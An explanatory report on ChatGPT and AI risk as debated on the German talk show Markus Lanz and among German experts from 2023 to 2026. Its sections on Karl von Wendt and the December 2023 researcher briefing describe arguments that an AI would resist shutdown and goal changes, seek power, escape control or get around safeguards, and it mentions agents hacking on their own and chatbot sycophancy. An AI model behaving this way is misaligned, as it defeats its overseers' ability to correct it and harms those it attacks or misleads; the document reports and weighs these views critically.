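# ChatGPT and AI risk on the German talk show Markus Lanz in 2023

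## What kind of programme is Markus Lanz, and what AI news reached its viewers in 2023?

*Markus Lanz* is a German late-night talk show named after its host, a journalist and presenter from the German-speaking part of northern Italy. It has run since June 2008 on ZDF, one of Germany's two national public television broadcasters, which is funded mainly by a household fee. The show was in its fifteenth year when ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, made artificial intelligence (AI) an everyday subject in early 2023.

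### The programme

New episodes go out late on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday nights and last about 75 minutes. The team normally records them in a Hamburg studio a few hours before broadcast, though some go out live. According to Express' *Letzte Lanz-Show* (2026), a report from the German news agency dpa, the last episode before the 2026 summer break was due to run from 23:25 to 00:40. Such an episode falls on two calendar dates, which can make it harder to match a press report to a broadcast.

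Four or five guests sit together in the studio. Lanz usually questions them one at a time, and the others may join in. Most episodes have no single topic. A politician may have to defend a government decision in the first half hour, for example, and an author or scientist may then talk about something unrelated. When a story is big enough, several guests may discuss it. On its web page *Markus Lanz*, ZDF describes the programme's content only as current topics of relevance to society.

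AI may fill only one part of an episode, so a guest list alone is not enough to tell how much time the subject got. Elmar Theveßen, ZDF's Washington correspondent, was the show's most frequent guest in the 2025/26 season, with 18 appearances, but ZDF told dpa that he had often contributed to only part of a programme.

The format also affects what guests get to argue, because they give their views on AI in answer to the host's questions. Lanz can be a forceful questioner. In January 2014, more than 230,000 people signed a petition for his dismissal after he repeatedly interrupted the left-wing politician Sahra Wagenknecht. He later expressed regret, describing his manner as rustic and even personal. A guest who spends ten minutes on job losses may be answering a question about jobs and may worry more about something else, so quotations from the show are hard to interpret without the questions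 that prompted them.

The regular guests that Express listed for 2025/26 were mostly political journalists, politicians and security experts, with no AI researcher among them. If the mix was similar in 2023, other guests would have challenged an AI specialist's claims more often on political than on technical grounds.

About 1.5 million people watched each episode of *Markus Lanz* on television in the 2025/26 season. The average in 2017 was 1.58 million, so a similar audience in 2023 is a reasonable guess. ZDF's 2024 report to Germany's state parliaments put its main channel's share of television viewing in 2023 at 14.6%, the highest in the country for the twelfth year running. The channel's audience skews older. *Tendenzen im Zuschauerverhalten* (Zubayr, Haddad and Kupferschmitt, 2024) puts its share of viewing at 16.8% among people aged 50 and over and 7.1% among those aged 14 to 49. The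 talk show's own audience also skewed older in 2012, when it drew 13.1% of all viewers and 6.8% of the younger group.

Many people also watch online. ZDF's *Format-Hitlisten* for 2022 list 37.4 million views for the show in the ZDF Mediathek, the broadcaster's online video library, which made it second among ZDF's information programmes. With roughly 130 episodes a year, that would be a little under 300,000 views per episode. These views cannot simply be added to the television audience, because a view counts as soon as the video starts. Television still dominated in 2023, when online viewing made up no more than 5% of the total across the four big German broadcasting groups, according to Zubayr and colleagues.

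### How ChatGPT produces an answer

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). During training, the program predicts how a passage continues, compares its prediction with the real text, and adjusts its internal numbers to give the right word a higher probability next time. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

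Given the words "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign a probability of 75% to "Canberra", 20% to "Sydney" and 5% to all other words combined. If the program draws a word according to these odds, it will write "Sydney" one time in five. It then adds the chosen word to the text and predicts again. After "Sydney", a likely continuation might be a clause about the city's harbour, so the program would elaborate on the mistake in fluent English.

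The percentages are invented, and the ChatGPT of 2023 would almost always have named the right capital. It did worse with facts that appear rarely in its training text, such as the career of a minor politician or the title of an obscure article. The basic procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true. True statements tend to get a high probability because many people have written them down, but a false statement can also get one because it resembles what people write. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations.

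In *Sprachmodelle, Robotik, Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion*, the transcript of a Science Media Center press briefing from March 2023, the computational linguist Hinrich Schütze of LMU Munich told German journalists that next-word prediction was about fifty years old. The size of the models and of the text collections was new. OpenAI had also found ways to use the models' learned abilities more flexibly. Ordinary text contains little dialogue, so a raw model converses badly until further training brings out the skill. Schütze thought developers had reduced crude faults such as racist output and hallucinations by orders of magnitude but had not eliminated them.

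Schütze worried most that a model can sound completely certain when it is wrong, and that it cannot judge how sure it ought to be. People are not used to this, because they generally assume that a person who sounds so certain has a reason. He did not expect more data and larger models to solve this problem, stop hallucinations, or let a model explain how it reached a decision. He expected researchers to spend the next 10 to 30 years on new methods that could work alongside the existing ones. He acknowledged that others in the field disagreed and thought greater scale would solve every problem.

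### The events of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application they knew of. On 14 March OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. A week later Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to a limited number of users. In the same weeks researchers from Google and the Technical University of Berlin presented PaLM-E, a model that processes images and a robot's sensor readings as well as text. Marc Toussaint, a Berlin co-author, told the Science Media Center briefing that such a system could work out from a picture whether an object was within a robot's reach.

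Almost immediately afterwards, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter, dated 22 March. It called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The proposal was narrower than many headlines implied, since it would not have ended AI research in general or affected existing products such as ChatGPT. Signers included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, but the leading laboratories did not pause their training.

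On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton, then 75, had helped to develop the neural networks behind modern AI and had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for that work. He wanted to speak about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. A famous inventor's alarm at his own field was probably easier for a television audience to grasp than the letter.

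The extinction statement came on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It is a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and goes on to place that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and so did the heads of the companies building the most powerful systems: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Its brevity helped it attract such a broad group. It doesn't call for a pause, make a forecast or specify how AI might cause an extinction, so people who disagreed about those things could still sign it.

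The United Kingdom held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including Germany, the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration there. It acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional.

Meanwhile, the European Union was negotiating the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal would regulate AI according to its use, banning a few practices and imposing strict duties on high-risk uses, for instance in hiring. A general chatbot fits this approach badly because it has no single use, so negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models. These rules became one of the hardest points in the final talks. The European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement late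 on 8 December 2023. The Act entered into force in 2024, so anyone who discussed it on German television in 2023 was discussing a draft or, in the last weeks of the year, the outline of a deal.

### Which dangers people meant

In these debates, "the danger of AI" meant at least five different things, and people often switched between them within a few sentences.

False information was the danger that viewers could test for themselves. It needs no ill will, since a chatbot can mislead a user who asked an honest question. How much damage this does depends on how people respond, and here the experts at the Science Media Center briefing disagreed. Nicole Krämer, a social psychologist at the University of Duisburg-Essen, contradicted Schütze. In her view people had become good at judging what they find on the internet, and they would soon learn the same with ChatGPT, partly because the media were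 already reporting its errors. She added that many people distrust algorithms to begin with. Her comparison has a weak spot, since a search engine shows which website a claim comes from, while the early ChatGPT gave an answer with no visible origin. Krämer herself saw another obstacle. The way ChatGPT types out its reply suggests a person at a keyboard, which she considered a deliberate choice by the manufacturer. Her group was still testing whether this raises trust. (The model does generate text piece by piece, so the display is not pure theatre, but OpenAI could have shown each answer only once it was complete.)

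Job losses, by contrast, become more likely as the systems get better. Schütze expected the disappearance of many occupations that mainly involve collecting and condensing knowledge. He named customer service, where he said the change had already begun, and perhaps accounting. Many people would have to retrain. His list of threatened jobs was a first guess, since he compared the technology with the internet and the smartphone, whose uses nobody could have listed in advance.

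The concern about concentration of power is about who owns and controls the technology. Few companies have the money and computing power to train the largest models. The pause letter objected on democratic grounds to leaving decisions about it to "unelected tech leaders". Someone can share this concern and still think that talk of extinction is nonsense. Some critics went further and suspected that such talk helped the big companies by making their products sound more powerful than they were.

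Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, for example through fraud, propaganda, cyberattacks or weapons development. The system may work exactly as its user wishes. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them. Alignment is researchers' term for the effort to make systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, increases the worry about loss of control, because a system that can plan and act as well as people do might also get around their attempts to switch it off. The pause letter included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The extinction statement is compatible with both risks, since a terrorist with an AI-designed virus and an AI that escapes its makers'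 control could each cause a catastrophe.

Schütze raised a milder problem than loss of control. He expected people to be tempted to let language models decide questions of law, medicine, tax and investment. They would hand over these decisions voluntarily and could in principle take them back. On a talk show the two problems may sound alike, and the popular image of AI doesn't help viewers tell them apart. Krämer observed that the media strongly shape how people see robots, often with stories of evil machines that want to rule the world. The loss of control that concerns researchers could come from any capable program with a badly chosen goal, even if it is neither evil nor a robot.

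## Which 2023 episodes discussed ChatGPT and AI risk, and what was said?

The dates and guest lists of any 2023 *Markus Lanz* episodes about ChatGPT or the dangers of AI are unconfirmed. It is also unconfirmed whether the technology commentator Sascha Lobo or the physicist and science presenter Ranga Yogeshwar appeared on the show that year, and unknown what guests may have argued about AI.

Lanz and his guests probably mentioned ChatGPT at some point in 2023, most likely in the weeks of the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google. But a short exchange could easily be missing from an episode's title and description. Checking each of the year's broadcasts and the next-day reviews in the German press might turn one up.

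Videos of the 2023 episodes may no longer be available, because ZDF has not always kept episodes online. The political scientist Christian Lammert appeared on the show on 31 January 2017, and that episode was due to stay in the ZDF Mediathek only until 1 May, according to FU Berlin's *Christian Lammert debates Trump's first weeks in office* (2017). ZDF may have kept the 2023 episodes for longer. The university's notice is still online and lists the date, the topics and Lammert's fellow guests. A similar notice from a guest's employer or publisher could settle whether someone appeared in 2023.

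### Programmes that are easy to confuse with it

Yogeshwar did take part in a television discussion about ChatGPT that sounds much like an episode of *Markus Lanz*. MIRMI's *Robots and artificial intelligence*, a web page from the Technical University of Munich's robotics institute, lists him with three other guests:

- Alena Buyx, then chair of the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament
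- Judith Gerlach, Bavaria's minister for digital affairs
- Dagmar Schuller, an AI entrepreneur and vice president of the chamber of commerce for Munich and Upper Bavaria

A Pepper humanoid robot running ChatGPT also sat at the table. The page gives no programme, broadcaster or date. Gerlach left the digital ministry in November 2023, so if the page gives the office she held at the time of the discussion, it took place within about eleven months of ChatGPT's release. A Bavarian minister and a Munich business representative would fit a regional programme better than a national talk show recorded in Hamburg, though that is only a guess. Either way, the page is not evidence that Yogeshwar was on *Markus Lanz*.

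In early February 2023, a ZDF journalist also interviewed Ruth Stock-Homburg, a management professor in Darmstadt, about ChatGPT for another programme, the consumer show *WISO*. According to TU Darmstadt's *The ZDF is visiting us* (2023), they discussed how ChatGPT works and what development it still needed before companies could use it. The broadcast date had not been set when the university posted its notice on 15 February.

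Buyx spoke about the dangers of AI on ZDF's political programme *Berlin direkt* and on the news channel n-tv. TUM's *Discussion about Artificial Intelligence* summarises the two appearances together. She said that AI offered great opportunities but also carried risks, and that societies therefore had to shape and control it. A recent warning from developers and scientists, including the head of the company behind ChatGPT, prompted the appearances. This was probably the extinction statement, since Altman signed it but not the pause letter, which would date her appearances to around the beginning of June 2023.

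Lobo has discussed AI on *Markus Lanz*, but the appearances that can be dated came after 2023. Particle.news' digest *Live TV Chatbot Demo Puts Youth Safety and AI Regulation in Sharp Focus* places his live conversation with ChatGPT on the show at the time when Australia's social media restrictions for under-16s took effect, which was December 2025. ZDF's *Markus Lanz vom 20. Oktober 2026* (2026) lists him and Buyx among the guests for an episode on cyberattacks by AI agents.

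## What have Sascha Lobo, Ranga Yogeshwar and Markus Lanz said about AI since ChatGPT appeared?

Sascha Lobo is a German author who comments on digital life, best known for his long-running column in the news magazine *Der Spiegel*. Ranga Yogeshwar is a physicist from Luxembourg who became one of Germany's best-known science journalists through his television programmes. It is unconfirmed what either man expected of ChatGPT in 2023, which danger he put first, or whether he supported the pause letter. Their statements from 2025 and 2026 are a poor guide to their views in 2023, because AI had since become much more capable and the public debate had changed with it.

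### Lobo and Lanz on confiding in chatbots

Lobo's live conversation with ChatGPT on *Markus Lanz* aired on Tuesday, 16 December 2025. *What Does This Mean, of Course?!* (Ground News, 2025) includes press summaries that outline his disagreement with the host. The regional news site kreiszeitung.de reported that more and more people were confiding in chatbots instead of friends. Lanz was sceptical of the trend, while Lobo stressed the opportunities of AI, which is a weaker position than recommending chatbots in place of friends. Another outlet thought his demonstration had also shown the potential dangers of such conversations.

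The usual argument for confiding in a chatbot is that it is available at any hour, and that people may tell it things they would be ashamed to tell anyone they know. The main objection is that it may agree too readily with a user whose belief or plan is harmful, because developers use people's ratings of answers to adjust their models, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. A friend might object, or notice that something is wrong without being told.

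Whether people benefit from talking to a chatbot depends largely on what it replaces. It may help someone who would otherwise have talked to nobody, but leave people worse off if they stop calling their friends. A demonstration in a television studio can show how natural the conversation sounds, but not which of these cases is more common.

According to Ground News' *Spectators of Markus Lanz Go to the Barricades*, the news site derwesten.de reported some viewers' complaints about the programme under a headline about second-hand embarrassment. One reviewer mocked Lobo's hairstyle and wrote that he had tried to put the subject in order and failed spectacularly. These reactions don't show what the wider audience thought, since annoyed viewers are more likely to write in.

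### The episode of 20 October 2026

Ten months later Lobo was back on the show. The other guests were Alena Buyx, a medical ethicist and former chair of the German Ethics Council; Hans Uszkoreit, a computational linguist and AI researcher; and Christoph Schell, who runs KUKA, a maker of industrial robots in Augsburg. ZDF gave the episode two subjects: the danger from AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks on their own, and the possible uses of robots.

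An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps. The chatbot of early 2023 mostly returned text, and a person decided what to do with it. An agent can run commands on a computer, read the results and use them to choose its next command. In a cyberattack, it might look for a weakness, write code to exploit it and, if the code fails, read the error message and try again.

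If an agent attacks "on its own", that can mean misuse, where a criminal names the target and the agent does the rest, or loss of control, where nobody wanted the attack. Secure software helps against both, but catching criminals does nothing about an agent that attacks without being told to.

#### The dispute over Bill Gates's warning

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had told the American broadcaster NBC that AI could trigger events that kill up to a billion people. His was one of a growing number of warnings about existential risks after AI systems had carried out hacking attacks on their own, according to *Gates* (2026), a report in the Brandenburg newspaper MOZ.

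In *Bei „Markus Lanz“ wird klar, warum die KI-Giganten gerade nach Vater Staat*, her review of the episode, Ewald (2026) reported that Lobo said he had barely managed to suppress the urge to gag. Lanz sided with him, saying that his own reflex to such a statement was to get incredibly angry. Because he shared Lobo's irritation, Lanz had less reason to press him on it.

Anger at the warning doesn't show that it is wrong. Gates described something that could happen. A critic can argue that AI offers no plausible route to so many deaths, or that a route exists but is too unlikely to deserve the attention. The second argument needs a very low probability, because even a 1% chance of a billion deaths amounts to ten million deaths on average, which would justify a great deal of precaution. However, Gates's figure is an upper limit ("up to"), and attaching a large number to a vague event can frighten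 people without making clear what they should prevent.

Many critics instead questioned the motives of those who gave such warnings. Stoppel's *Warum warnen ausgerechnet KI-Konzerne vor der Apokalypse?* (2026), an article for the news channel n-tv, reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were describing apocalyptic scenarios in public and that critics suspected a calculation that had little to do with real concern. The article used the label "doom trolling". Critics had similarly suspected in 2023 that such talk advertises the companies' products. In *Natürlich können wir sie aufhalten* (2026), a podcast episode from Übermedien, a website that covers the media, the journalist Eva Wolfangel accused news organisations of repeatedly spreading the AI companies' narratives and of having a weakness for dystopias.

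Suspicion of a chief executive's motives is a reason to discount what he says about his own product, but it is a weaker reason to discount people who have little to gain. Stoppel (2026) reports in *Wie könnte eine Super-KI die Menschheit auslöschen?* that by September 2026 the departure of an Anthropic employee had fuelled the debate, and some insiders thought extinction within a few years was a real risk. An employee who gives up a well-paid job isn't promoting the company. Such people may still be mistaken, and colleagues at the same laboratory may share the same errors, but a critic then has to address their argument rather than their motives.

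#### Why AI companies asked for state action

According to the headline of Ewald's review, the programme made clear why the AI giants were calling for the state. An alternative headline says the digital expert, meaning Lobo, explained why they were calling for President Trump. German journalists had already offered an explanation in the preceding weeks, though it should not be taken as Lobo's. MOZ's *Trump erfüllt die kühnsten Hoffnungen der Milliardäre* (2026) reported that Trump now seemed ready to regulate AI providers, which suited them very well.

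One common explanation for why a company would want to be regulated is that rules cost large companies relatively little. A safety test that costs ten million dollars is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue, but it may keep a start-up out of the market. Official approval can also reassure customers and give the company a defence if something later goes wrong.

The rules could still be useful. A company can profit from a law that the public also needs, as makers of safe cars may profit from crash tests. It is better to judge the law by what it would require than by the company's motive. The largest companies would have something to lose if the law could stop them from releasing a dangerous model, but the critics' suspicion would look much more plausible if it mainly required paperwork that those companies already produce.

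Schell complained early in the programme that Germans talked far less about progress than about how to regulate it, which he saw as a contradiction. As the head of a robot manufacturer, he has a commercial interest in that view. Ewald thought the rest of the evening showed that the question of control was justified.

#### Catastrophe and superintelligence

Lanz interrupted Buyx while she was speaking about "relatively catastrophic" AI doom scenarios, judging by the headline of Express' *Als Expertin über „relativ katastrophale Untergangsszenarien“ durch die KI spricht, muss Lanz* (2026). The headline mentions only a female expert, but Buyx was the only woman among the guests. It doesn't show how likely she thought these scenarios were. As an ethicist, she may have been warning of them or explaining what others fear.

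Uszkoreit described how rapidly the technology was developing, and Lanz responded with an urgent warning about the consequences. Lanz was therefore not dismissing the dangers of AI in general when he objected to Gates. He may have had other consequences in mind, or he may have shared some of the concern but found the figure of a billion deaths irresponsible.

The discussion also touched on whether AI was already superintelligent, the question in the headline of Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Ist KI schon superintelligent?* (2026). Uszkoreit, Buyx and Lobo argued about the risks, but it is unconfirmed how each of them answered that question. Superintelligence usually means an AI that is better than the most capable people at practically every mental task, which goes further than AGI, so outstanding results in mathematics or programming are not enough. Someone with a looser definition could answer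 yes, so two guests may disagree about whether AI is superintelligent even if they agree about what it can do.

The question is therefore also a poor way to judge the danger. An agent that is good only at hacking can still cause serious damage to a computer network.

Lobo's statements from December 2025 and October 2026 don't show a change of mind. He stressed opportunities in the first episode and attacked Gates's warning of mass death in the second. His tone was similar, but the two conversations were about different dangers. Someone can reject Gates's warning and still worry about fraud, surveillance or the power of a few companies.

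### Yogeshwar's worry about lost skills

On the day of that broadcast, the online radio station detektor.fm published a conversation with Yogeshwar, recorded before an audience at a podcast festival in Düsseldorf. *Wie verändert Innovation unsere Gesellschaft, Ranga Yogeshwar?* (Lebedjew, 2026) summarises his remarks, which were unrelated to *Markus Lanz*. The podcast is about climate and energy, which helps explain why he treated AI as one part of a wider upheaval that also includes digital surveillance and the consumption of resources.

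Yogeshwar was especially critical of AI increasingly taking over people's thinking. "AI is stealing the processes from us at the moment," he said, giving writing and making music as examples. He thought it very important to say "stop" in some places.

He bases his argument on the difference between a result and the work that leads to it. A student who writes an essay has to decide what she thinks, notice where her reasons are weak and find a better order for them. If a chatbot writes the essay, she gets none of that practice. This danger exists even if the AI makes no mistakes and stays under human control, and it may grow as the systems improve, because people then have less reason to do the work themselves. Hinrich Schütze raised a similar concern in 2023 about people handing decisions to language models, although he was thinking of decisions in fields such as law and medicine.

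The "stop" Yogeshwar wanted also differs from the one in the pause letter, which was aimed at laboratories. He was talking about how people use AI, and asked what really helps us and what we can do without. A school could follow his advice by having pupils write their first drafts without a chatbot.

People have handed skills over to machines before, often with good results. Few would want to return to long division by hand for everyday sums, and AI lets people make music who otherwise never could. Yogeshwar's position is most convincing for skills that people need to judge the machine's work. Someone who has never learned to build an argument will find it hard to spot a bad one in a chatbot's fluent text. It is less clear who should decide where to stop. He called for a change of values and a more conscious use of technology, which leaves most of the decision to individuals and institutions,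 but a student whose classmates all use AI may find it hard not to.

He applied the same reasoning to climate policy. In his view, replacing fossil technologies with electric ones doesn't solve the basic problem if people never question how much they consume. In both cases he doubted that better technology was enough, and he didn't want people to celebrate every innovation as progress.

### What Lanz says when he is not the host of the talk show

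Lanz gives his own opinions more freely in *Lanz + Precht*, a ZDF podcast on current politics and society that he presents with the philosopher Richard David Precht. In a July 2026 episode, he said that the great AI boom and the euphoria about AI in the United States were "completely over", even if the stock markets did not yet show it. He based this claim on what he had observed there in the previous few weeks.

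He then predicted, in what he called a bold thesis, that the next American election campaign might come down to a politician who promises to protect the population from AI and keep it away from them, and that this politician might win. Express' *Steile These* (2026) reports these remarks, along with Lanz's doubts about leading German politicians' promises of new prosperity through AI.

Public enthusiasm for AI could end while the technology is still advancing. People may even turn against AI because it is improving quickly and they fear for their jobs. Lanz didn't separate enthusiasm from progress when he asked Precht whether AI might be finished before it had really begun. Precht didn't think so, but he did agree about the timing in Germany, where he thought people tended to become enthusiastic about something only after it had worked elsewhere. "We are relatively late on the train," he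 said.

Precht considered AI a fundamental upheaval of society, and thought Germans talked about its economic success but far too little about its other effects. When nobody addresses these, he argued, people develop phobias, fears or panic, which helps those who know how to exploit such feelings, presumably political parties. His view is hard to reconcile with Schell's complaint three months later that Germans discuss regulation too much and progress too little. Both were giving impressions, however, and Precht may have been thinking of politicians' speeches about growth and Schell of the rules that affect his industry.

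Another episode of the podcast, *#243 (Wie KI Kriege führt)*, dealt with AI in war. According to its description on Audible, the massive attack on Iran would not have been possible without AI's prior analysis of a large amount of data. The hosts also discussed the role of Palantir, an American data analysis company, and its chief executive, Alexander Karp. When AI is used this way, it does what its users want, so the concern is who has this power and how they use it.

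Lanz was sceptical of AI in several ways between December 2025 and October 2026. He doubted that people should confide in chatbots, thought the enthusiasm in the United States had ended, and worried about the pace of development that Uszkoreit described. His anger at Gates is an exception and suggests he is also wary of the most extreme warnings. It is unconfirmed whether he already held these views when ChatGPT was new.

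## How did German researchers, politicians and writers judge the danger in 2023?

Few people in Germany argued publicly in 2023 that AI might escape human control. Researchers and writers more often put other dangers first, and several thought talk of extinction made those dangers harder to address.

### Von Wendt's case for loss of control

Karl von Wendt was one of the exceptions. He wrote a doctoral thesis on AI in 1988, founded several start-ups and publishes novels about the risks of AI under the name Karl Olsberg. Reinhard Heil, who studies the consequences of technology at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, interviewed him for a journal. They published the conversation, *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?*, in March 2024, but much of it is about 2023.

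Von Wendt thought people might lose control of an AI because it was more intelligent than they were, or because it had spread through computer networks like a virus and nobody could remove it.

Von Wendt began with a problem that economists know from dealings between people. It is hard, for example, to get a contractor to build a house exactly as the client wants. The client may explain the job badly, and the contractor may want to do as little as possible for the money. The work is also hard to check, because defects often show up only years later. He thought these problems would be worse with AI, because people understand it less well than they do each other and cannot take it to court.

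Von Wendt then argued that almost any goal leads an AI to the same intermediate goals. An AI cannot reach its goal if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. For the same reason, it would resist changes to its goal and try to gain power and influence. It could do all this without malice or a wish to live. It would, however, have to be able to make long-term plans using a model of the world that includes itself, which von Wendt said GPT-4 and Google's Gemini did not yet do.

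Heil asked whether such thought experiments belonged to science fiction, and whether only AGI could escape control. Von Wendt thought a much narrower system might also do so. If it was very good at planning and manipulating people, it could be dangerous even if it could not do everyday tasks such as frying an egg. He feared the critical phase might begin before the end of the decade.

The argument gives a good reason to think a planning system would benefit from resisting its operators, but it doesn't show that training will produce a system that reasons this way, or that such a system would succeed. Von Wendt called the conflict of interest almost inevitable, which seems too strong, because developers might find a way to train systems to accept correction. He answered that nobody knew how to specify a goal without loopholes, and that no solution was in sight.

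He wanted companies to stop developing more powerful general AI systems until people knew how to control them, and he supported calls for a moratorium. He did not want to stop all AI development. He admired AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and believed that specialised systems like it could solve almost all scientific and social problems without this danger. He admitted that general systems were more practical and economically attractive, which made companies unlikely to agree to a pause.

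Heil later led a project on uncontrollable AI from 2024 to 2025, funded by the federal research ministry, according to ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*. For one of the project's papers, he and two colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed articles on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, according to Human-IST's summary, *AI going rogue* (2026). In *AI going rogue*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) recommended paying less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how society uses AI. Their criticism of the literature is serious, but a poorly supported claim may still be true. The review also covered only journal articles in two large databases, while much of the debate takes place elsewhere.

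### Four researchers on AGI and alignment

On 1 December 2023, a day after ChatGPT's first anniversary, four researchers answered journalists' questions about AGI and alignment. OpenAI had just dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman, and there were rumours about a secret OpenAI algorithm named Q*. Science Media Center published the transcript as *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz* (2023).

Holger Hoos, an AI professor at RWTH Aachen University, took the most drastic position and wanted a ban on research that aims to create AGI. He didn't think AGI was close, but he thought society was far from ready to handle it responsibly. He expected inequality to grow if robots could do every job in a factory, and he thought even a life of leisure would deprive many people of the purpose they find in work. He also saw no technical reason for progress to stop at the human level. Beyond that level, he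 would worry greatly about losing control, because an intelligent system can get around many safeguards.

Kristian Kersting, a professor of machine learning at TU Darmstadt, did not expect to see AGI in his lifetime, at least by the most ambitious definition. He joked that ChatGPT could not even blow out its own birthday candle. He meant that machines lacked many human abilities, such as a sense of touch and an understanding of social norms, and that teaching a machine to bake a pizza was harder than people assumed.

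Kersting's pizza example and von Wendt's fried egg example show that the two men were addressing different questions. Kersting's examples are good evidence that the AI of 2023 was far from matching people at everything, but much weaker evidence about the danger of AI.

Hoos compared AGI to an asteroid strike, a risk he said people should take seriously before they spot an asteroid three years from impact. Kersting replied that nobody discusses asteroids as though they mattered as much as climate change, but the open letters had given AGI that kind of prominence. He feared that people were using the subject as a smokescreen. Hoos agreed that AGI should not dominate public debate and that other problems were far more urgent, such as generative AI being used to manipulate the many elections due in 2024. He still wanted some researchers to work on AGI's risks, just as some astronomers watch for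 asteroids.

By the end, their positions were closer than their opening statements suggested. Kersting also supported regulation. He even suspected that German law already prohibited creating AGI, because it bans human cloning and he saw no difference between cloning in cells and in circuits. That comparison is doubtful, since an AGI need not copy a human. He also told the journalists that he was an investor in the German AI company Aleph Alpha, so he had a financial interest in the technology's reputation.

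The sharper disagreement was about alignment. Marcus Liwicki, who works on machine learning at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, explained OpenAI's approach in three steps. AI is first trained on human feedback, then helps people make better and less biased decisions, and finally takes over the research into improving the first two steps. Liwicki warned that a system might drift from human values once people were no longer involved, but he considered the third step more utopian than feasible. He also thought AGI was far off, partly because of the energy it would need.

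Jessica Heesen, who researches media ethics and the philosophy of technology at the University of Tübingen, objected to the phrase "human values". She said that right-wing populists have human values too, and that making a lot of money is also a value. In her view, people first have to negotiate which values should count, and better machine learning cannot do that for them. Hoos agreed, and saw no sign that OpenAI was trying to include a broad range of values.

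Heesen also thought alignment worked almost as a marketing device, because OpenAI imagined a malicious superintelligence and then supplied the tools against it. The company seemed to ignore an established field of computer science that deals with fairness, accountability and transparency. She dismissed one popular scenario, in which an AI told to cure lung cancer kills everyone so that nobody can get it, as completely unrealistic science fiction.

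Yet Heesen accepted that AI systems already had a certain autonomy and could get out of control, for example through feedback loops. She treated this as a product safety problem that calls for testing and legal liability. She and von Wendt therefore disagreed mainly about how bad such a failure could get and whether ordinary safeguards would contain it. The lung cancer story does little to settle that disagreement, because it is easy to reject without considering less absurd failures. Von Wendt himself called a similar story, about an AI that makes paper clips, deliberately exaggerated.

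### Critics who put present harms first

Urs Gasser, a professor of technology governance at the Technical University of Munich, criticised the pause letter within days of its publication. In TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023), he said the letter drew attention away from ChatGPT's existing problems, such as misinformation and bias, and from existing rules and technical standards. He thought a worldwide pause would be impossible to enforce and that six months was too short to introduce the safeguards proposed in the letter.

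Gasser conceded that probably nobody knew how to train extremely powerful AI to be always reliable, honest and harmless. This makes his position harder to defend, because companies were going to build more powerful systems anyway. His alternative was to develop the technology and its safeguards together, step by step, which can work only if the safeguards keep up. It also included outright bans on some uses, such as autonomous weapons, and stricter duties where the risks were greater.

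Judith Simon, a professor of ethics in information technology at the University of Hamburg and a member of the German Ethics Council, had mixed feelings about the letter. In *KI ist ein sehr konservatives Instrument* (2023), an interview with the foreign policy magazine IP, she said her first impulse had been to welcome a pause, because she too felt that events were overtaking everyone. But she distrusted some of the signers, including Elon Musk, and did not believe that AI might take over the world.

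The extinction statement annoyed her. She said the people who had put ChatGPT on the market were now acting as if they had nothing to do with it, and Altman was treating AI as a force of nature when it was his company's product. She considered discrimination the greatest danger. A system that predicts who will repay a loan or commit a crime learns from records of an unequal society, so its predictions repeat old injustices. Unlike extinction, such discrimination had already happened. She wanted penalties high enough to hurt companies that broke the rules.

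Von Wendt pointed out that more than 200 well-known scientists had also signed, and he wanted people to debate the arguments rather than the signers' motives. He was responding partly to Sascha Lobo. According to Heil, Lobo had warned that focusing on speculative risks served the AI companies by distracting from present risks.

The publisher Barbara Budrich and the computer science student Jannik Esser blamed human interests rather than the machines or the warnings about them. In *ChatGPT auf dem Weg zur Weltherrschaft*, Budrich and Esser (2023) found these interests behind copyright violations, cheating in exams, disinformation and the control of information. They argued that AI only made it easier for people to get what they wanted. But they based this conclusion on examples they had chosen, and a list of misuses cannot show that misuse is the only danger.

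In *Narrative der Weltbeglückung*, a June 2023 essay in Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik, the media scholar Roberto Simanowski wrote that copyright, plagiarism, job losses, hallucinations and deepfakes dominated the talk shows. In his view, these topics suited television because some were entertaining and guests could have wonderful arguments about whether lawyers, journalists or programmers would lose their jobs first. He considered most of these dangers mere problems of adjustment.

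Simanowski worried more about the opinions built into a language model. When researchers asked GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, to summarise an Australian proposal for stricter gun laws, the summary included a warning about losing the right to self-defence, an American concern contrary to the spirit of the proposal. Unlike a printing press, which adds no opinions to the books it prints, a chatbot can spread the majority view in its training data wherever people use it, a subtle danger that is hard to show in a television studio.

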